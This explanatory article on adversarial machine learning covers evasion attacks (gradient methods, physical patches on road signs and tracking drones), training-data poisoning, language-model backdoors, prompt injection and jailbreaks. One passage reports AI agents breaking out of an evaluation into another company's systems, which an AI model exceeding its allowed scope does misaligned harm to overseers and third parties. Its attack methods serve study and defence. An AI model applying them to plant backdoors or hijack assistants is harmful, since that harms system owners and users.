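# Securing machine-learning systems against adversarial manipulation

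## What it means to manipulate a machine-learning system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. In machine learning, a training procedure sets a program's behaviour from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules. An adversary, meaning a person or group who deliberately tries to make such a system fail or serve another purpose, can exploit that dependence on examples. Such attacks predate today's chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had shown by 2004 that altered messages could fool learned spam filters, and by 2006 that false examples could corrupt a tool that learned to recognise computer worms.

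A machine-learning system consists of a model, which is the function that training produces, together with its data, software, sensors, tools and human operators. An adversary may attack the model to defeat the system, but the system can sometimes keep working even when the model fails.

### From examples to a decision

An airport baggage scanner is a convenient example because it is easy to imagine who gains from its mistakes. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman et al., 2019) describes a project by Duke University and the scanner maker Rapiscan, with funding from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The team collected X-ray scans of bags containing diverse threats, trained several neural networks to find them, and built the networks into the Rapiscan 620DV, a scanner in the TSA's fleet. The prototypes ran in real time.

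Training of this kind starts from scans for which people have recorded the right answer, called the label: a knife in this corner, nothing in that one. A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Write *θ* for the weights, *x* for a scan, *y* for its label (1 for a threat, 0 for none) and *f_θ(x)* for the score that the network gives the scan. (A real detector scores many regions of each image. One score per bag keeps the notation short.) Given *n* labelled scans, training looks for the weights that make the average error small:

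minimise over *θ*: (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f_θ*(*x_i*), *y_i*)

The loss *L* is a number that grows as the score departs from the label. The procedure computes the loss on a batch of scans, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats. Developers then measure the model on scans they held back from training, and once it is good enough they fix the weights and put it to use with a simple rule:

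raise an alarm if *f_θ*(*x*) ≥ *t*

Somebody has to choose the threshold *t*, and lowering it catches more weapons but also stops more harmless bags. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that no aviation security algorithm can find every threat without ever mistaking a harmless item for one.

An alarm is only an input to a decision. According to the TSA's *Computed Tomography*, officers using its newer three-dimensional scanners inspect any bag that requires further screening. Officers also look at the image of every bag, whether or not it triggers an alarm, though Uniting Aviation, in *Artificial intelligence*, expects software to reduce the number they must review. When an officer no longer looks at a bag's image, the score alone determines the decision.

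Models that produce text work on the same principle. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a huge body of writing. The output may also be used to make decisions. In the preprint *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) imagine an assistant that summarises alerts and recommends how severe each one is in a security operations centre, where staff watch a company's network for intrusions. An adversary plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert that no human analyst hears about.

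### A flaw with no faulty line

Suppose the scanner misses ceramic knives that lie flat against a laptop. In ordinary software, a missed case usually traces back to an instruction that a programmer got wrong or left out, and someone can correct it with a patch. The scanner's code may contain no such mistake. The code that multiplies and adds the weights works as intended, and the miss comes from the combined effect of the weights, which reflect what the training scans did and did not contain.

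Allahbakhsh and colleagues contrast traditional software, whose intended behaviour developers encode in explicit instructions, with learned models, which map inputs to outputs in a way that nobody can specify exhaustively. To repair the scanner, engineers would collect scans of ceramic knives on laptops and retrain the model. Retraining can change the scores of unrelated bags, so the engineers must also repeat their old tests. Training data is also expensive. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed two kinds of explosives detector for baggage scanners, and the abstract of *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications* describes the neural-network version as more powerful but less agile, because it needs large amounts of training data.

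A buyer can read open-source code for signs of tampering, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the same way. They also note that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with formal proofs of security under stated conditions, while widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. The evidence for most defences is therefore that they have worked in tests so far, which is weaker than a proof because an attacker can try something new.

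An attack of this kind can also look like ordinary use. The smuggler with the ceramic knife puts a bag on the belt as every passenger does, without stealing a password or breaking into a computer. Conventional security is still necessary, because the scanner has accounts, network connections and software updates, and an intruder who can set *t* to an impossibly high value doesn't need to fool the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues concede that in many systems, compromising ordinary computing resources will remain the most important route of attack.

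### Saying who the adversary is

Calling the scanner secure means little without specifying the adversary. A threat model describes the adversary's goal, knowledge, access and resources, and the stage at which the attack takes place. A security claim holds only against the adversary described in the threat model.

The two formulas above show where an attack can enter. During training, an adversary might alter the scans *x_i*, the labels *y_i*, the weights *θ* or the code that runs the procedure. Corrupting any of these is called poisoning. Once the scanner is in use, the adversary can usually alter only *x*, the scan of one particular bag. Altering an input so that the model gets it wrong is called evasion.

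Threat models most often go wrong about the attacker's access. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on models of the scanner's type. An attacker may control the training data, the model's weights, the source code, or the inputs at the time of use, or may only be able to send queries and see the answers. The sixth is a restriction on attackers, who can alter training examples but cannot choose the labels. A passenger has only partial control of the inputs. He chooses what goes into the bag, but the image that reaches the model also depends on the physics of X-rays and how the bag settles on the belt. Editing individual pixels would require access to the scanner's computer, so an experiment that allows it overstates what the passenger can do.

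Query access varies just as much. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can evade a model by querying it, typically fewer than 1,000 times. That is a small number for a cloud service, but an adversary testing a baggage scanner at a checkpoint would have to take a suspicious bag through security up to 1,000 times and would be arrested well before finishing. An adversary who can afford a scanner of the same type can run the trials in private, so the threat model should include the adversary's resources.

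Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only query it, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between, perhaps the network's design but not its weights. An attacker such as a smuggler rarely has white-box knowledge. Researchers assume it anyway, to test the system against the worst case and because designs seldom stay secret.

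Here are three adversaries whom the operator of the scanner might have to consider.

| Adversary | Stage | Goal | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Use | One bag passes | Contents of his own bag | Has watched the scanner at work |
| Contractor who labels scans | Training | The model overlooks one kind of weapon | Some of the scans and labels | Training data, not the weights |
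| Employee of the model's supplier | Training, then use | Any bag with a secret marking passes | Weights and code, later a marked bag | Everything |

Checking the labels carefully may catch the contractor, but it won't catch the smuggler. It may also miss the supplier's employee, who can change the weights after the labelling is finished.

### The NIST taxonomy

The most convenient map of these attacks is the work by Vassilev and colleagues already cited, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. Its status is modest. The guidance is voluntary and sets no legal requirement. NIST uploaded a corrected file on 1 April 2025 and, on the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues, noted on 3 June that page x still contains an error. (Page x, in the front matter, carries the first part of the index of attack types, so anyone copying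 category names from it should check for a revision.)

The taxonomy sorts attacks first by the type of AI system, then by the stage of the life cycle and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Predictive AI assigns a category or a number to an input, as the baggage scanner does. The taxonomy describes three main classes of attack on predictive AI: evasion, poisoning, and privacy attacks that extract information about the model or its training data. Generative AI produces new content such as text or images. The main classes of attack on it are supply-chain attacks, which include poisoned data and maliciously built models; direct prompting attacks, in which the user is the attacker; and indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads.

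The taxonomy separates predictive from generative systems, though both learn from data, for two reasons. First, more parties may be involved in building a generative system, which gives an attack more ways in. A developer may gather training text from all over the internet, a second company may adapt the resulting model, and a third may connect it to email and databases. Second, a language model receives its instructions and the data it is to work on as one stream of text, so an attacker who can write into the data can try to write instructions. The generative half of the taxonomy therefore includes a capability that the predictive half lacks, "resource control", which is the power to change a document or web page that the model will later take in.

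The split is useful, but its categories overlap. Poisoning and model extraction occur in both, and people also use generative models for predictive tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. Vassilev and colleagues exclude attacks on the platforms that host a model, which they assign to traditional cybersecurity. They also exclude design flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, outside adversarial use.

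### What the attack damages

Computer security has long distinguished three properties that an attacker can violate, and the taxonomy keeps them. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, as when the scanner lets a knife through. An attack on availability denies other people timely and reliable use, for instance by slowing the scanner's computer until the queue backs up. An attack on confidentiality exposes something secret, such as the weights or the training scans. Vassilev and colleagues call this "privacy compromise", the usual term in the field. For generative systems they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

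Stealing a model is serious, but it does not manipulate the model's behaviour. If a competitor copies the scanner's weights, the scanner will still give every bag the same score. Theft can, however, make later manipulation easier. A smuggler's accomplice who has the weights moves from black-box to white-box knowledge and can test ways to fool the scanner in private.

Manipulation can also lead to a breach of confidentiality. For example, an attacker may send a message whose hidden text causes an email assistant to forward private correspondence. This is manipulation because the attacker has deliberately changed the model's behaviour, but the harm to the victim is a loss of confidentiality. It helps to ask separately how the attacker changed the behaviour and what the victim lost.

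Four related terms are easy to confuse because people use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The definitions below follow NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), except that the definition of robustness is narrower. That document is part of a framework that NIST is now revising.

- Security is the system's ability to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability against people who attack it.
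- Safety means that the system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly under a stated class of manipulations.
- Reliability is the probability that the system works correctly for a stated time under stated conditions of use.

NIST uses "robustness" to cover performance under a variety of circumstances, hostile or not. Readers may therefore want to check which sense a vendor means, since a scanner that copes with bad lighting and worn conveyor belts may still miss items packed to deceive it.

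### Hard cases

Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer a test that separates manipulation from other failures. They write about penetration testing, in which people are hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They count a failure of model behaviour as a penetration only if there is a feasible path for an adversary, a defined threat model, an observable behaviour that the model shaped, and a violated system objective.

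A traveller packs an oddly shaped souvenir next to a bottle, and the scanner misses the pocket knife he had forgotten underneath. This is an accident because nobody meant to deceive the scanner. Yet a smuggler might produce an identical image on purpose, and the score can't be used to tell which it was. The two cases differ in their cause, which matters in practice because accidents happen only as often as odd bags turn up, whereas an adversary who discovers the same weakness will pack every bag that way.

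In a jailbreak, a user talks a chatbot into giving answers that its developer forbade. Under the developer's threat model, the user is the adversary, because the developer restricted the system's outputs, often to protect third parties, and the user set out to defeat those restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly classify jailbreaks under misuse enablement. If only the user's purpose counted, there would be some reason to say that nobody had attacked the system, since the user asked for something and got it. A threat model must therefore also specify whose objectives the system has to meet.

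The adversary may be the party that built the model. A vendor might sell an airport a weapons detector that works well except when a bag carries a certain pattern, in which case it reports nothing. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. The model does what its maker designed it to do, but the airport bought it to find weapons in all bags, so judged by the airport's objective this is clearly manipulation. Vassilev and colleagues treat malicious models from third parties as a supply-chain attack, and cite research in which backdoors survived the buyer's own further training.

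The last case has no attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools, broke out of an internal security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". When an agent exceeds its scope like this, the victim has suffered an intrusion, but the case falls outside the definition because the misconduct is the model's own and nobody has manipulated it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list "agentic misalignment" among their adversarial pathways, which is hard to reconcile with their own requirement that there be an adversary. The listing meets that requirement only if someone learns that an agent tends to exceed its scope and arranges the circumstances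 in which it will.

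## Altering the inputs a model receives

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. The smuggler at the baggage scanner, for example, needs a version of *x*, the scan of his bag, that the model gets wrong. Most methods for finding adversarial examples reuse the mathematics of training.

Where training adjusts the weights to make the loss *L* small, an evasion attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem in roughly this form:

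maximise over *δ* in *S*: *L*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

Here *δ* is the change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could swap the image of a knife for the image of a shoe. The most common limit lets each pixel value change by at most a small amount *ε*, which keeps *x* + *δ* inside a box centred on the original image. The box is a crude proxy for the changes a person would not notice, and Mądry and colleagues themselves call for more comprehensive measures of how similar two images look.

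### Following the gradient

The quickest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call it the fast gradient sign method. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss for the correct label. Next comes the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, which is one number per pixel: positive if brightening the pixel would raise the loss, negative if darkening it would. This costs little, because training relies on almost the same calculation. The attacker throws away the sizes of these numbers, keeps the signs, and moves every pixel by the full *ε* in the harmful direction:

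*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇_x *L*(*f_θ*(*x*), *y*))

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues set *ε* to 0.25. People can still read digits altered by that much, but one deep network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An *ε* of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change how the classifier GoogLeNet labeled a photograph.

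One big step works well only if the loss keeps rising in the same direction. Projected gradient descent avoids that assumption by taking many small steps and recalculating the direction each time.

1. Pick a random starting point inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every pixel by a small step *α* according to its sign.
3. Put any pixel that has left the box back on the nearest edge. (This is the projection.)
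4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If there is time, start again from other random points and keep the input with the highest loss.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 in total. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limit was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and their hardest test took 20 steps of 2. They had trained the CIFAR-10 model on adversarial examples to harden it. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack and 45.8% after the 20-step attack. Testing it only with the one-step attack would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

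Neither method is sure to find the worst input in the box, because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the peaks it reached all had similar heights. They concede that an isolated higher peak could still exist, but conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find anything much better.

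### Why small changes add up

Changes too small to notice can overturn a model's confident answer. The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model that multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each feature by 0.1 in either direction. Changing one feature moves the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. But if the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, all 1,000 changes raise the score, for a total of 1.0. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03 (one standard deviation).

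Suppose a bag scores 0.5 above the alarm threshold. The chosen changes take the score well below it. Random noise of the same size would need a fluctuation of about 16 standard deviations to get the score under the threshold, which in practice will never happen.

For *n* features with average weight size *m*, the chosen changes move the score by *εmn* and the random ones by about *εm*√*n*, so the attacker's changes have about √*n* times the effect of noise. This ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, and it grows with image size. A model that copes with a noisy sensor may therefore still fail against an adversary. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise added, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of its examples.

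For a truly linear model, the fast gradient sign method is the best possible attack when each input value can change only up to a fixed limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the same arithmetic explains adversarial examples in deep networks. These networks contain non-linear parts, but engineers design them to behave fairly linearly, which makes them easier to train. If so, a one-step attack ought to work, and adversarial examples ought to fill broad regions of the input space, since almost any large enough move in the right general direction will produce one. Both predictions fit their observations.

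Taken literally, though, the theory is wrong. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the theory were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the networks are significantly less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. The sum of many tiny contributions is still a good intuition for why high-dimensional inputs are dangerous, but it doesn't describe what a deep network computes. Because the theory takes the weights as given, it also doesn't explain why training produces a model that responds to patterns no person can see.

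### Predictive but fragile features

One answer is that those patterns are real. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they distinguish features that predict the label from features that still predict it after an adversary has made the worst permitted change:

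useful: the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is clearly above zero

robustly useful: the average of min over *δ* in *S* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) is still above zero

Ordinary training teaches a model to use any feature that lowers the loss. A faint texture that tends to occur in photographs of cats works as well as the ears do, but an adversary can reverse the texture without changing what a person sees.

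Ilyas and colleagues tested this by choosing a wrong class for each CIFAR-10 image by a fixed rule (cat for every dog, say), altering the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and relabelling it to match. To a person, the altered dogs still look like dogs, but they are labelled as cats. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. Its accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. When they chose the wrong classes at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training.

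The lower figure is more convincing. With random labels, a little information from ordinary visible features can leak into the new training set. Under the fixed rule, the visible features point firmly to the wrong class, so the network can only have learned to classify real images from the alterations, which therefore cannot be meaningless noise.

Fragile features do not account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate the examples that use such features from those that exploit a flaw in one set of weights, which they call adversarial bugs. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and checked whether the attacks changed the copies' outputs too. When each pixel could change by up to 3/255, 39.6% of the successful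 attacks barely affected the copies, shifting their outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. So an attacker limited to very small changes often exploits a bug, while one who can make larger changes nearly always alters features that other networks also use.

The boundary between fragile and robust features is probably not sharp. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous spectrum. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones, in that they respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but belong with shapes people would recognise.

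Crawford and colleagues took adversarial images and applied the kinds of random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95% of the time, but images the team had built to fool only one network reverted to the correct label about 86% of the time. Attacks of this second kind rely on a bug, so they are of little use to somebody who doesn't have the exact model or can't control the exact image.

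### Attacking without the weights

Both gradient methods need the weights. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. If the model returns a score, the attacker can nudge a feature up, then down, and compare the two scores to estimate the slope. Doing this for every feature of a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries per gradient, so practical attacks use searches that need fewer queries.

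A system that returns only a verdict, such as "alarm" or "no alarm", reveals less to an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on such systems that walks at random along the boundary between two answers. The attacker starts with an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the image he wants to get past the model, rejecting any step that makes the model answer correctly. The result is an input close to that image that the model still gets wrong. Later methods estimate where the boundary lies and so need fewer queries.

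The other route is transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, attacks it with full knowledge of its weights, and tries the result on the target. The attacker can train the substitute on the target's own answers, or avoid querying the target by using a group of substitutes. Fragile features are a natural explanation for why this works, since two models that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on their relabelled images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

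Attacks transferred from a substitute model usually succeed less often than attacks built on the target itself, and the size of the drop depends on the substitute. In CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, a hardened model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. A seven-step attack built with the model's own weights cut its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack cut accuracy to 64.2% when built on a separately trained copy hardened in the same way, but only to 86.0% when built on a copy trained solely on ordinary images.

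### From pixels to printed objects

So far the attacker has written pixel values straight into the model's input, as he can with a picture uploaded to a website. An attacker who works with a physical object needs a pattern that survives printing, distance, viewing angle and changes of light. The standard remedy is to include these variations in the optimisation, a technique with the name "expectation over transformation". The attacker simulates many views *t* of a scene *x* that contains a printed pattern *p*, and looks for the pattern that does most damage on average:

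maximise over *p*: average over *t* of *L*(*f_θ*(*t*(*x*, *p*)), *y*)

The attacker also faces different limits. A sticker can use any colours but can cover only part of the object. It can be plainly visible, as long as it doesn't make people suspicious.

The review by Vassilev and colleagues describes early examples of altered inputs, including printed spectacle frames that caused face recognition to miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else, and black and white stickers that led a classifier to misread road signs. Fraudsters have succeeded with simpler methods. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the identity service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

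Military forces have long hidden equipment from human observers, and the same methods may work on models. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that an adversary can use camouflage, concealment and deception even when cyber defences are strong, but it gives no success rates.

Attacks on road signs have had the most thorough testing on commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system under real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks that hide a sign from the recognition system on four car models from leading US brands. They used stop signs and 25 mph signs, and built the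 attacks on publicly available substitute models because the manufacturers do not publish theirs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Errors in reproducing the attacks probably don't explain the commercial cars' resistance. When Wang and colleagues repeated the attacks on the academic models at the original distances, they got success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, close to or above the published figures. Against certain functions of the cars, the attack still worked every time, in one case with a method whose published transfer rate was below 20%. As predictions of success on commercial cars, transfer rates between academic models were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

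Part of the reason may be a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation, in which the car remembers a sign it has detected until it has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. If there were ten such moments and they were independent, which is unrealistic, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would succeed overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A false sign that fools the car 10% of the time at each moment would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to include memorisation, some attacks' reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box knowledge.

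In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person by camera. They printed a pattern on an umbrella, which the person being followed opens towards the drone. The drone's model draws a box around its target in each video frame, and the pattern makes the box shrink, so the drone flies closer to compensate. The researchers chose an umbrella because a sheet of paper is barely visible from the air and a projector needs the right light and a flat surface close by. The threat model covers tracking within 20 metres, the typical range for consumer drones that follow people.

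Xie and colleagues first tested the attack on a drone they had built, whose tracking model they knew completely. It succeeded in 100% of these white-box physical trials, where success meant drawing the drone near enough to catch it, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. They then demonstrated the attack on three commercial drones whose models they didn't know, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, and these demonstrations ended in capture or a crash. The 100% figure doesn't cover the commercial drones, but the demonstrations are good evidence that a printed object can defeat a product on sale today. Police forces in the United States already use drones of this kind to follow people.

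### Files that must still run

An image with a few wrong pixels is still an image. A program with a few wrong bytes may not start, and malware that doesn't start is no use to its author. On the other hand, malware need not look like the original to a human eye, so its author can change a great deal of it as long as it does the same job. The box around *x* is the wrong limit on both counts. What the attacker has to solve is closer to this:

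maximise over *x′* in *V*(*x*): *L*(*f_θ*(*φ*(*x′*)), *y*)

*V*(*x*) is the set of working programs that do what *x* does, and *φ* is the step that turns a file into the list of features the model receives. A gradient can indicate which features to change, but there may be no working program with the resulting list. The attacker therefore searches within *V*(*x*), making edits that preserve the program's behaviour, such as adding material it never uses, and keeping those that lower the detector's score.

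Network traffic has similar constraints. If a detector receives the number of packets, their average size and the total number of bytes, an attacker who alters one figure must alter another to match, and the receiving computer must still be able to parse the message. Vassilev and colleagues describe two methods that satisfy these constraints. FENCE builds the dependencies between features into a gradient attack. The other method learns the rules as logical formulas and adjusts each candidate input to satisfy them. Both methods' developers found that attacks borrowed from image research tend to produce traffic that could not exist.

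These constraints make evasion harder, but commercial detectors can still be evaded. Researchers found a universal attack, a modification that works across many inputs, against Cylance's malware detector. Others trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. Vassilev and colleagues stress that these were demonstrations, not attacks by criminals.

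The best record of criminals' methods that Vassilev and colleagues cite comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect people's passwords. The detector combines several models and passes doubtful pages to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 pages that its image classifier had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which requires no knowledge of the model, and none seemed to have used an optimisation method. The 100 pages made up about 2% of the sample, but the sample excluded any page that the detector had confidently passed as harmless.

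## Corrupting the training data or the model

Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model itself, and the change lasts until somebody retrains or replaces the model. A contractor who mislabels scans and a supplier's employee who edits the weights are both poisoning the model, although they have different goals.

Some attackers want to make the whole model worse. If the contractor labels knives as harmless at random, the scanner gets less accurate on everything, and its developers will probably notice when they test it on held-back scans. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this sabotage and consider it relatively easy to detect. Other attackers use targeted poisoning to cause a single mistake, such as letting one particular suitcase through. This is harder to notice because the test scans are unlikely to include that suitcase. A backdoor gives the attacker more freedom because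 he can choose later which suitcases carry the trigger.

An attacker with access to the finished model can skip the data and alter the weights, which Vassilev and colleagues list separately as model poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne think developers can easily spot crude tampering, because weights set to zero are visible and random noise makes the loss jump compared with earlier saved copies. They worry more about an intruder who replaces the whole file with a model poisoned elsewhere, and they recommend signing each saved copy so that a replacement fails the check. That won't help an airport with a dishonest supplier, who would simply sign the backdoored version. (An attacker can also plant documents in a database that a language model consults during use, but this leaves the weights alone and works more like prompt injection.)

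### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a simple scanner reduces each bag to two numbers, *k* and *m*. *k* is 1 if the scan shows a blade and 0 if it doesn't. *m* is 1 if a small foil triangle lies in the corner of the bag and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score is *θ₁k* + *θ₂m*, and both weights start at 0. The scanner raises an alarm when the score is 0.5 or more. The contractor has slipped two poisoned scans into a training set of ten.

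| Scans | Blade (*k*) | Foil triangle (*m*) | Label (*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bags with knives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 harmless bags | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 poisoned bags, each with a knife and a triangle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Fitting the four ordinary knives requires *θ₁* = 1, and fitting the poisoned bags requires *θ₁* + *θ₂* = 0, so *θ₂* = −1. With these weights the score is *k* − *m*, which fits all ten labels exactly and leaves no error for training to correct.

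The developers now test the model on new bags. None contains a foil triangle, so *m* is always 0, the score equals *k*, and the model gets every bag right. A model trained without the two poisoned scans would give the same answers. But when a smuggler puts a triangle next to his knife, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 and the scanner raises no alarm.

Clean scans don't undo this, because *m* is 0 in all of them and so they have no effect on *θ₂*. Each poisoned scan lowers *θ₂* slightly every time it is used in training. If the developers added a million clean scans and went through the data once in batches of the same size, the poisoned scans would still lower *θ₂* by about the same total amount. Real networks don't separate their features so neatly, and training on clean data can gradually remove a backdoor. Still, the example suggests that the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their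 share of the data.

### How an outsider reaches the data

The contractor's job gives him access. An attacker without such a job can corrupt training data through the public web, where developers collect much of it.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled, when some of the domains have expired and are for sale. Anyone who buys one controls what later downloads from it contain. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million captioned images, or about 40,000 images.

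Developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. An attacker who can predict when the next snapshot will reach an article can insert a false sentence just beforehand, and the snapshot will keep it even if editors delete it within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the text fragments that a language model processes. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set for language models. That share probably doesn't hold for the newer Dolma 3, in which all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents.

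Public code repositories are also open to anyone. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in GitHub repositories, that the language model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. They present this as proof that such attacks already happen, but their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the case needs independent confirmation.

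Comment sections reach far more of the web than Wikipedia does. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text for many language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. The team then swapped poisoned comments for real ones in saved copies of the pages and ran these through the tools used to prepare Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

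0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This estimate is for one set of filters and may be too high, because a site can block automated comments in ways that don't show up in its saved pages. The same analysis ruled out poisoned advertisements, whose text never reaches the extracted page.

Companies also train models on users' reactions to the models' answers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attackers could repeatedly coax a model into giving biased answers and rate them thumbs-up, but cite no experiment. They expect most other attacks on the later stages of training to require an insider, because the data used in those stages is largely private.

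### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of a model's training data. That assumption had made poisoning large models look impractical. If the share were 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

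The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

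Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The team gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

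The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

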